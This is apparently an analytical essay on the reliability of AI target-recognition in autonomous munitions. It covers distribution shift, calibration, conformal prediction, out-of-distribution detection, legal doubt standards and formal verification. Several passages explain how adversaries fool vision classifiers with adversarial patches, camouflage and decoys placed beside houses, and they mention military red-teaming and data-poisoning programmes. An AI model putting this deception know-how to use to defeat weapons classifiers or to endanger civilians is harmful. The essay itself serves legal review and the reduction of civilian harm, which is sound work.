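Robustness research aims to keep error rates low when conditions differ from those in training and testing, either because the weather or terrain has changed or because an enemy is trying to make the weapon fail. If smoke or new terrain raised the share of civilian vehicles that the hypothetical munition mistakes for tanks from 0.1% to 1%, the share of wrong detections would rise from 2.6% to 21% in the place with 20 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles. In the place with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, it would rise from 30% to 81%.

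### How conditions change

Let *x* be what the sensor records and *y* the correct label. Training and test images come from a distribution P(*x*, *y*), and the objects the weapon encounters in use come from a distribution Q(*x*, *y*). Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Each can be written as a product of two factors. For example, P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*), where P(*y*) describes how common each class is and P(*x* | *y*) describes how its members appear in the sensor data.

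If only the mix of objects changes, the class proportions shift from P(*y*) to Q(*y*), but each class looks the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines this as label shift. The munition's two rates stay at 95% and 0.1%, so the commander only needs new counts of tanks and civilian vehicles. But "civilian vehicle" is a broad class, so if tractors replace cars, the class as a whole looks different and the 0.1% rate may no longer hold.

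**Appearance.** If snow covers the tanks, or the army fits a different camera, Q(*x* | *y*) differs from P(*x* | *y*). Both rates can then change, and counting vehicles won't show by how much.

The correct labels may change while the sensor records the same things as before, so that Q(*x*) equals P(*x*) but Q(*y* | *x*) differs from P(*y* | *x*). *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an abstract example in which random errors corrupt the labels but not the inputs. In a war, the enemy might start moving troops in the white vans that bakers drove last month, and robustness to weather wouldn't help a system label those vans correctly.

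A winter offensive can bring all of these changes at once.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An enemy can pick Q deliberately. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, write the attacker's problem as choosing a change *δ*, from a set *Δ* of changes within the attacker's power, to make the model's penalty as large as possible:

max L(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with *δ* in *Δ*

For an adversarial patch, *Δ* contains only patterns that fit on a limited area of the object. The same formula covers camouflage and decoys if *Δ* contains other things, such as netting, paint or inflatable tanks. Traditional camouflage has to deceive people, but an adversarial pattern can fool the model even when it is obvious to a person. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I names camouflage and decoys as lawful ruses, so a reviewer should expect both.

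When a pattern hides a tank, the attacker loses a target. A decoy beside a house is worse for civilians, because the munition may strike the decoy and kill the people in the house for almost no military advantage. Wang and colleagues study only attempts to hide vehicles from detection, so their results are more relevant to whether the weapon works than to whom it might wrongly hit.

Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform under changed conditions or deception. A munition may fail on one vehicle in a thousand across randomly chosen scenes, but an enemy who has studied it will create the scenes in which it fails.

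### Recent measurements

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors that look for people in drone images. It added simulated smoke, dust, rain, glare, darkness and other conditions to the images, and kept each detector's threshold fixed, as a user in the field would. On one data set, one detector found 89% of the people in clear images, 86% in the heaviest rain, 39% in the thickest smoke, 6% in the thickest dust and none in light as dim as dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who work at a high school, have released their code and results.

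Smoke and dust had reduced image contrast by almost the same amount, so contrast would not have predicted such different results. Glare caused the opposite kind of error, raising another detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 over the same 862 images. That is a twentyfold increase, compared with tenfold in the munition example. Averaging such results into one robustness score would hide them, as *AVID* (2026) also notes. Reviewers should ask for separate figures for missed targets and false alarms in each condition.

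*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to combat. European defence companies and laboratories ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. The footage showed people, civilian cars and military vehicles, including T-72 tanks. It had never been public, so no detector could have trained on it.

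The best detector had an average precision of 29.3%, where 100% is perfect. Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms over all thresholds. Some of the low scores came from harmless differences, such as a predicted box that left out a tank's gun barrel. But the detectors only had to tell vehicles from people, not tanks from cars. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial.

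Sometimes the important change is in the sensor. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a model trained and tested on a data set that shows heat in false colours scored 0.42, compared with about 0.69 to 0.75 for models trained and tested on each of three other sets. Models trained on greyscale thermal images scored below 0.1 on the false-colour set. The colours may account for part of the drop, but the scenes and camera positions also differed.

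### Methods for making models more robust

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader or synthetic data | Images from more places, or generated images | A model trained on a wider range of conditions | Conditions that nobody included, or that the generator depicts badly |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled images sorted by place or season | One model that relies on clues useful in all of them | Places where those clues mislead |
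| Adversarial training | Images that an algorithm has altered to fool the model | A model that resists alterations of that kind and size | Other alterations, and often ordinary images |
| Large pretrained models | A model trained on a vast general collection, with few or no military images | A classifier that needs few examples | Views that are rare in the collection, such as those from the air |
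| Adaptation in use | Unlabelled images from the new place | Adjusted scores or an adjusted model | Adjustments that add errors without anyone noticing |

**Broader data.** The Pentagon's Project Maven, which finds objects in surveillance imagery, first trained its vision model on images from Afghanistan. The model was not useful in Ukraine when Russia invaded, so the military added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

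Developers who lack real images can generate some. The instructions in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) ask for vehicles on desert sand, in muddy fields and in dust storms, and for bad surveillance footage as well as sharp photographs. Simulated conditions may not carry over to real ones, though. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors further on artificially darkened images, which raised the share of people found at simulated dusk from zero to between 6% and 19%. On 300 real night images, one of these detectors found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before. (Those images showed city streets, so darkness was not the only difference.)

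Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, had more success by combining real and generated images. They trained detectors on aerial images of New Zealand and tested them on images of Utah. They also generated Utah-like images using real images of Utah that people had labelled only as containing a vehicle or not. One detector's average precision rose from 62.9% to 75.4%. An army could do the same with reconnaissance photographs, if it has them before the attack.

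In one version of **domain generalisation**, developers train the model to lower its penalty in whichever place it does worst, instead of its average penalty. The model described earlier used churned earth as a clue for tanks. If its developers add a region where trucks also drive through mud, relying on the ground raises the penalty, and the vehicle's outline becomes more useful. But if the ground is a good clue in every region they sampled, this training does not discourage the model from using it. WILDS, a 2021 collection of data sets with real shifts, became a standard test for such methods, which at the time seldom did consistently better than ordinary training.

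Tuning a model in response to field tests can also narrow the range of conditions in which it works well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep tuning a weapon to do well in temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered both.

During training, Wang and colleagues black out the background around labelled vehicles and cover parts of the vehicles with random patches. They later mix the original images back in so that the model doesn't learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car. With fewer than 1,000 training images, this method raised the model's confidence on vehicles with adversarial patches by up to 0.32 compared with the best earlier defences. It also helped in physical tests with printed patches. The main experiments used a fixed camera above a street, which is a much easier setting than a moving drone.

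In **adversarial training**, developers repeatedly attack the current model, then train it on the altered inputs that result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model was right on 93.6% of unaltered images and on 75.3% of images that an attacker had altered slightly. The best ordinary model was right on 99.5% of unaltered images, so the robust model made nearly thirteen times as many errors on them. If attacks always fooled the ordinary model, the robust one would make fewer errors overall only if an enemy had altered more than about 7% of the images.

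Developers have also tended to overstate how robust their models are. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks, most had overestimated their robustness by over 10 percentage points. Defences can cause errors of their own, too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a defence that looks for patches and erases them did well on digital images but tended to mistake people for patches in real photographs. A weapon with that defence might fail to register a person standing next to its target. (Formal verification, a later section's subject, can sometimes prove that a model resists every alteration below a given size.)

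*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2025) tested large models pretrained on internet pictures and captions. The models had to identify 18 types of military vehicle behind increasing amounts of simulated snow, rain and other obstructions. Without any military training, one model identified 55.6% of the unobstructed vehicles. After the researchers trained a new final layer on 16 photographs of each type, it identified 88.0%.

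Robustness here means average accuracy over all levels of snow divided by accuracy without snow. After the extra training, that ratio fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying it by the clear-weather accuracy gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after. The training therefore made clear-weather accuracy a much worse guide to accuracy in snow, even though the model did no worse in snow than before.

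General models have also done poorly on aerial images. In Fang and colleagues' test on images of Utah, three detectors that accept any object name but had no aerial training scored between 9% and 18%, while ordinary detectors trained on images of New Zealand scored 53% or more. None of these experiments included the leading general models of late 2026, which may do better.

Adapting a model to a new place sometimes requires only the mix of objects there. Suppose a developer trained a model on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. A tank score of 0.92 then means odds of 11.5 to 1. In a place with 25 civilian vehicles per tank, the odds become 11.5 to 25, so the corrected score is 0.32 and a munition with a threshold of 0.90 would hold fire. *Label Shift Estimation* shows how to estimate the new mix from unlabelled images. The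 correction works only if tanks and civilian vehicles look the same as they did in training.

Adapting the model itself to a new appearance is riskier. Fang and colleagues tried five methods that used unlabelled images of Utah, starting from each of two training sets. In nine of the ten cases, the adapted detector scored lower than an ordinary detector of the same type that had not been trained on images of Utah. The researchers could measure this because they had labels for Utah. A drone that adapted its detector in flight would have no labels to check it against, and the adapted model would not be the one its reviewer had approved.

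### DARPA's programmes

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has paid for much of the work on deception. Its *GARD* programme aimed to defend models against it. The programme's public results include Armory, a testbed where researchers can test their defences against known attacks and vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's central AI office and that the programme was due to wind down that year.

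Its successor in this area, SABER, tests whole systems. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have mostly tried attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and the security risks of fielded military AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) set out a 24-month programme with four experiments. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the programme. No results from the exercises appear to be public yet.

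A red team's report could be more useful to a legal reviewer than another defence. If the report showed, for example, that the weapon struck decoys in six of ten trials in a village, the reviewer could restrict the weapon's use near houses.

### Fewer errors, or a known number of errors

A more robust weapon makes fewer errors in new conditions, but its commander may still not know how many to expect. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025), a DARPA-funded study, shows the difference between reducing errors and predicting them. The researchers used a simulator to make aerial images of a city and trained six detectors of the same design, each on images from one kind of weather. They then tested all six on three sets of images with mixed weather. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed objects and false alarms, for three of the detectors.

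| Trained in | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Training in snow or fog helped a great deal. Tests in familiar weather did not show this, since the clear-weather and fog detectors scored almost the same in them. Each detector's scores on its best and worst mixed sets also still differed by about 0.25. A commander with the snow detector would have a better weapon than one with the clear-weather detector, but would be just as uncertain about how it would perform in the next place.

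Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully predict the labels in new data, or even how common each label is, without assumptions about the type of shift.

Supporters of robustness research can fairly reply that halving the munition's error rate in smoke would spare civilians whether or not the commander knew about it. Robustness also makes old tests useful in more conditions. A reviewer with evidence that the error rate stays below 0.2% in rain and dust can stop restricting the munition to clear weather.

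I think the reply is right about civilian harm, but the second part depends on that evidence, which robust training doesn't supply. Testers could get it by measuring the error rate in 19 places, chosen at random from all those where the army might use the munition. A twentieth place chosen the same way would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest error rate. The highest of the 19 rates is therefore a 95% upper bound for the next place, provided the testers measured each rate accurately. This upper bound would be lower for a more robust munition, and the commander could use it to estimate expected harm. The method's weakness is that it assumes places are chosen at random, when the enemy influences where battles happen and what the munition's sensors detect there.

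Other researchers try to estimate accuracy in a particular new place without labelling any images from it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several methods, including importance weighting. Importance weighting weights each labelled test image by Q(*x*)/P(*x*), where Q(*x*) is how likely the image is in the new place and P(*x*) is how likely it is in the original test data, so that images typical of the new place count for more.

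For example, suppose that 95% of the civilian vehicles in the munition's test were on roads and 5% were in ploughed fields. The munition mistook 0.05% of the vehicles on roads for tanks and 1% of those in fields, so its overall error rate was about 0.1%. If unlabelled drone footage shows that 90% of the vehicles in the new place are in fields, the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.05% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 0.9%. An artillery officer gets this kind of figure from a firing table, and it helps answer the question about expected harm.

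The estimate relies on Q(*y* | *x*) being the same as P(*y* | *x*), which fails if the enemy has started using civilian vans. It also can't cover conditions missing from the test. If no test image contained snow, there are no snow images to give more weight to. The figure for fields may also be imprecise, because only 150 of 3,000 test vehicles would have been in fields. *Counterfactual Model Testing* notes that most research has made strong assumptions about where the change comes from. The paper tries to handle changes in the population and in data quality together, as happens when an army moves to new terrain and finds it full of smoke.

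If there is time, people can check the estimate by labelling a small sample. If a reconnaissance drone with the same sensor as the munition films 300 separate civilian vehicles in the new valley, and the munition's classifier mistakes none of them for a tank, the commander has an upper bound of 1% on the rate of such mistakes in that valley. The bound may no longer hold if the weather changes.

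## Uncertainty estimation: when the weapon should decline to act

Field tests measure a munition's error rate across many vehicles, but the munition has to decide about one vehicle at a time. Uncertainty estimation is meant to put a number on the risk of error in each decision, so that the munition can hold fire if the risk is too high.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the objects it gives a 90% tank score are tanks. A calibrated model can still be useless. In the place with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, a model that gave every vehicle a tank score of 0.25% would be calibrated but could not tell the tanks from the civilian vehicles.

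To measure calibration, testers group labelled test images by score and compare each group's average score with the share that the model got right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images *n* in each group out of *N* in total:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |share right − average score|

Suppose a model scores 600 of 1,000 vehicles at about 0.95 and gets 540 (90%) right. It scores the other 400 at about 0.70 and gets 300 (75%) right. Score and accuracy differ by five points in each group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%. But a munition with a threshold of 0.90 fires only at vehicles in the first group, where the model is overconfident, so a reviewer should ask for the gap in that group.

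Developers can correct overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw outputs by a constant *T* before converting them into scores, and choose the *T* that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images held back from training. With *T* = 2, scores of 0.92 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.03 for car become 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. Tank is still the top class, but its score is now too low for the munition to fire.

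The correction fits the conditions in which those images were taken. The model that used churned earth as a clue gave tank-like outlines on churned earth a score of 0.995, which was accurate for its training images. If tanks and trucks are equally common in spring and every truck is in a ploughed field, the model still gives these outlines 0.995, but about one in ten of the objects with that score is a truck. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where accuracy partly held up.

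The broadest recent evidence comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Models that started from large pretrained ones were better calibrated in both familiar and new conditions. For single models, it also helped to add unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten other images, to the set used to correct the models' confidence scores. On several tasks, though, this made calibration worse in familiar conditions. A reviewer should therefore ask which conditions the developer calibrated the scores for.

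### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models, often trained from different random starting values, that all score each object. The average of their scores is the prediction, and the spread measures the uncertainty. If five models give an object scores of 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 for being a tank, the standard deviation is about 0.01. If they give another object 0.99, 0.85, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.15, it is about 0.31, and the munition should hold fire.

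Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, especially when the data differed from the training data and developers had calibrated each model before averaging their outputs. But models trained on the same images can make the same mistake. Every model in an ensemble might have learned to rely on churned earth, and they would then all classify a truck in a ploughed field as a tank. Rudner and Toner advise against treating ensembles as reliable where users must be able to trust a system to recognise when it is likely to fail.

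### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels, such as {tank} or {tank, truck}. The common version has four steps:

1. Collect *n* labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. For each example, compute how badly the correct label fits, for instance as 1 minus the score that the model gave it.
3. Sort these values from low to high and take the one at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable rate of misses. Call it *q*.
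4. For a new object, report every label for which 1 minus the score is at most *q*.

With 999 examples and *α* = 1%, *q* is the 990th value. If *q* is 0.93, the set contains every label with a score of at least 0.07. An object scored 0.92 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.03 for car gets the set {tank}. An object scored 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for car gets {tank, truck}.

The method guarantees that the true label is in the set with probability at least 1 − *α*, however poor the model, as long as the calibration examples and the new object are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new object's value then has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990 of the 1,000, by the same ranking argument as for the 19 test places in the previous section.

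*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) turns such sets into decisions about identity photographs. The system accepts a photograph if the set contains only "compliant", rejects it if the set contains only "violation", and otherwise requests a new one. A munition could similarly engage only when the set is {tank}.

That rule would not keep the share of wrong engagements below 1%. In the place with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, 99% coverage allows the set to omit the true label for about 20 vehicles. All 20 could be civilian vehicles with the set {tank}, and the munition would then strike four civilian vehicles for every tank.

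The errors can also fall mostly on one kind of vehicle. If 2% of vehicles are ambulances, a system can be wrong about half of them and still meet 99% coverage, as long as it makes no other errors. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* gives a more extreme case, in which a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else still achieves 90% coverage.

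Developers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately. For a guarantee of 99% on ambulances, they need at least 99 ambulances in the calibration set, which means filming about 5,000 vehicles if 2% are ambulances. To guarantee that at most 0.1% of civilian vehicles get the set {tank}, they need 999 civilian vehicles. If the model has only two classes, this amounts to setting the tank threshold just above the highest tank score among the 999.

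This guarantee is weaker than the one from the 3,000 error-free trials in the section on testing, though it looks easier to obtain. It averages over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. For the munition's actual threshold, the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%.

**New places.** Vehicles in a new valley are generally not exchangeable with those in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage is then at least 1 − *α* − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If 5% of the valley's vehicles are of a kind missing from the calibration set and the rest are as before, 99% coverage may fall to 94%. This bound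 is of little use to a commander, because nobody can work out *ρ* for a valley that nobody has filmed, and the extra errors may all involve the new kind of vehicle.

Methods that restore the guarantee need information from the new place. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, developers can apply the importance weighting described earlier to the calibration examples. This fully restores the guarantee if the same inputs still have the same labels and developers know the weights, but in practice they have to estimate the weights.

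*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses as labels for unlabelled images. It proves a minimum level of coverage for shifts of limited size. In the experiments, the method recovered some of the lost coverage by reporting larger sets of possible labels, which would make a munition hold fire more often.

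*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* makes no assumption about the kind of shift but requires a small labelled sample from the new setting. Part of the sample trains a second model to predict where the original classifier fails, and the rest calibrates the prediction sets.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A tank classifier that was never trained on tractors should ideally flag one as unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and most methods follow one of two procedures.

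The simpler procedure flags an object if the model's highest class score is below a threshold. The other uses the model's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes from the image. Developers calculate the average features of each class and how they vary, measure how far a new object's features are from the nearest class, and flag the object if the distance is too large.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither procedure tests whether an object is unfamiliar. A low top score means the model can't choose between the classes it has. A familiar tank half hidden by trees may get a low score, and an unfamiliar tractor may get a high one if it has the features that separate tanks from cars. The distance method fails when the model hasn't learned the features that would set the new object apart, because its training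 didn't require them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar object only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found that larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers did not remove the underlying problem.

### What no method can guarantee

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the stronger guarantee, coverage for each object and not just on average, is impossible in any useful form. If a method guarantees 99% coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, and no single input has a positive probability of occurring, then the method must include each label, right or wrong, at least 99% of the time. Even for a tank in plain view, the set would nearly always contain "truck", and a munition that fires only when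 the set is {tank} would almost never fire. This is because the exact image in front of the sensor has almost certainly never occurred before, and without further assumptions the labels of other images give no information about its label.

One option is to guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as ambulances or vehicles at dusk. Another is to assume that similar images have similar labels. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), assumptions of this kind give coverage at each input only as the number of examples approaches infinity.

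*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar objects for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Learning can fail when the two distributions overlap, because the same image can then come from either, but it can also fail when they don't. The paper also shows that learning is possible when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style.

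Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Even an algorithm with no preset limit on the number of examples it uses can fail when the distributions don't overlap. It can succeed if a minimum distance separates them, or if the density of one of them varies smoothly. In war, a minimum distance is plausible for a flock of sheep but much less so for a decoy, because people who build decoys try to reduce that distance.

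### How much doubt bars an attack

A munition that engages only when its score exceeds a set threshold automatically gives possible targets the benefit of the doubt that Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I require, but only about whatever the score measures. Sari finds several standards in use for how much doubt is enough to bar an attack.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges attackers to seek more information |
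| United Kingdom | Substantial doubt bars an attack |
| France, Spain | Attackers need reasonable certainty |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| United States | Attackers need an honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Only Norway's standard translates easily into a number (anything above 50%). In the place with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, about 70% of the munition's detections are correct. If lawyers applied the standards to that average accuracy, the munition would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's, which requires reasonable certainty.

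Many lawyers consider the ICRC commentary's standard unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Michael Schmitt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), also rejects a single threshold. In his view, attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would kill more civilians. Under the revised Pentagon law of war manual, which he discusses, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but may still attack despite some doubt. *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) had already criticised treating the required certainty as one fixed level, and Sari agrees.

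If they are right, the threshold the law requires depends on the circumstances, so it can't be fixed in the factory, and somebody has to choose the settings for different circumstances. By the formula in the section on specification, a munition whose threshold is normally 0.99 should use about 0.91 if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town and missing it is ten times worse than usual.

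Dividing the choice of threshold would be sensible. The developer can measure how the weapon behaves at each setting, the reviewer can set a minimum for each type of terrain, and the commander can raise the threshold for a particular attack. Leaving the whole choice to the commander would be risky, because a unit under fire has strong reasons to lower the threshold.

A probability also covers only part of legal doubt. A calibrated score of 0.95 describes how often the model is right about objects with that score, whereas the duty to verify concerns one object. The commander may also have information that the score doesn't reflect, such as a report that refugees are using captured army trucks. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that civilian protection will gradually weaken if states substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment. Sari's division of verification into steps suggests that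 the score can help in assessing how reliable the information is, but not in deciding what the object is in law.

Even expert labels can hide doubt. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* distinguishes data sets with one label per image from those that record how a group of people split over each image. If six of ten lawyers label a requisitioned bus as military, a single label omits the four who disagreed, and a model calibrated to such labels may report more certainty than the lawyers had.

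### What a higher threshold costs

To see how many tanks a higher threshold would miss, suppose that on a suitable scale the scores of tanks and civilian vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to give the hypothetical munition its usual rates of 95% for tanks and 0.1% for civilian vehicles. Suppose also that smoke makes tanks harder to distinguish, reducing the distance between the curves' peaks from 4.7 standard deviations to 3.

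| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | Tanks engaged in clear air | Tanks engaged in smoke | Wrong share of detections, 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.01% | 85% | 24% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 68% | 10% | 0.6% |

In clear air, a threshold that misses about a tenth of the tanks cuts the share of wrong targets from 30% to 5%, a trade many commanders would accept. In smoke, the same threshold misses three tanks in four. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in tests of a perception system for autonomous vehicles. As conditions worsened, the system declined to decide in 63.4% of cases, up from 13.5%. An army that finds its munitions idle in smoke will want to lower the threshold, so a reviewer should ask in advance how often they will hold fire.

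The lowest error rate in the table, 0.001%, would also be very hard to confirm. By the rule of three, testers would need to test 300,000 civilian vehicles without an error to support it. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve that far from the average.

Holding fire also doesn't end the risk if the munition keeps scanning. At 30 frames a second, a car in view for one second gets 30 scores. If each score has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one will is about 3%. Errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, which makes the real figure lower, but developers should still calibrate the decision for a whole pass over a vehicle rather than a single frame.

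### An error estimate that can be wrong

Uncertainty estimation arguably serves the law more directly than other research because it estimates how likely the weapon is to be wrong about a particular object. A reviewer can check the estimated error rates against labelled trials, and a commander can use them to decide when the weapon should hold fire. Human judgements rarely come with such a figure. Just Security recounts an investigation which found that one in five of the coalition's strikes against ISIS killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence.

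The main objection is that the estimates fail in unfamiliar conditions, when a commander most needs them. Rudner and Toner point out that models tend to fail on the same problems that violate the standard assumptions of conformal prediction, and that the violation often can't be detected. They warn that a display showing high confidence could then create false trust.

How damaging this is depends on the source of the doubt. A tank-like shape half hidden by trees is ambiguous, but its classes are familiar, so a calibrated model can give it a middling score, which supports the rules on doubt. A tractor scored at 0.97 is a different problem because the score gives no sign of the error. Testers can look for such cases by showing the munition objects left out of its training. If it holds fire on 300 different tractors, the rule of three puts the rate at which it would engage tractors in similar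 conditions below 1%, whatever the theorems imply about detectors in general. But this protects only the kinds of object that the testers thought to include.

For everything else, the commander needs precautions that don't rely on the score. Charles Trumbull, in Articles of War's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), imagines a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests flying it at night, when the buses are empty, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools and fitting a smaller warhead in towns. These precautions reduce the danger to children even if the drone gives a school bus a score of 0.99 for being an armoured vehicle.

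## Formal verification: what can be proved and about what

Testers can film 3,000 civilian vehicles, but the munition may encounter one that resembles none of them. Formal verification doesn't rely on a sample. It mathematically proves that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A reviewer has to examine both the set and the property closely, because for image classifiers the set is usually tiny and the property has little to do with the law.

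### Proving that a tank stays a tank

Most proofs about classifiers concern local robustness. Take an image *x* that the model classifies as a tank, and let *m* be the model's raw output for tank minus its highest raw output for any other class. The model is locally robust at *x* if

*m*(*x′*) > 0 for every image *x′* in which each pixel is within *ε* of the same pixel in *x*

If the image has 10,000 pixels and *ε* is two grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, each pixel can take five values, which makes 5^10,000 images, too many to test. A verifier, the program that looks for the proof, instead calculates how low *m* could go.

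For example, suppose one pixel's brightness can change by an amount *d* between −1 and 1, and a toy network computes two intermediate numbers, *a* = max(0, *d*) and *b* = max(0, −*d*). Many image models consist largely of units like these, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose also that *m* = 1.5 − *a* − *b*.

The verifier starts by bounding each layer. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *m* is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is below zero, the verifier can't yet rule out a change of class. The bound is loose, though, because *a* and *b* can't both be 1, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *d* is zero or more, *b* is 0, and if *d* is negative, *a* is 0. In both cases *m* is at least 0.5. The cases cover every *d*, so the property holds.

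*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine such splitting with linear bounds, which limit each value with a straight line instead of a fixed number. In the toy network, *a* is never above (1 + *d*)/2 and *b* is never above (1 − *d*)/2. These two limits add up to 1 whatever *d* is, so *m* is at least 0.5 and the verifier doesn't need to split. In a real network the lines fit less tightly, so the verifier still has to do some splitting.

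Splitting makes large networks slow to verify. In the worst case, each unit that could be either zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so 20 such units give about a million cases and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases, but no known method does so for every network. One of the competition's problem sets turns logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT into networks, so that the puzzle has a solution only if some input produces a certain output. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

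### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this cost by accepting a small chance of error. The system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and goes with the most common answer. If the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the model classifies a noisy copy as a tank with probability at least *p* (above one half), then the most common answer stays "tank" for every image within a distance of

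*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, too little for another class to become the most likely prediction.

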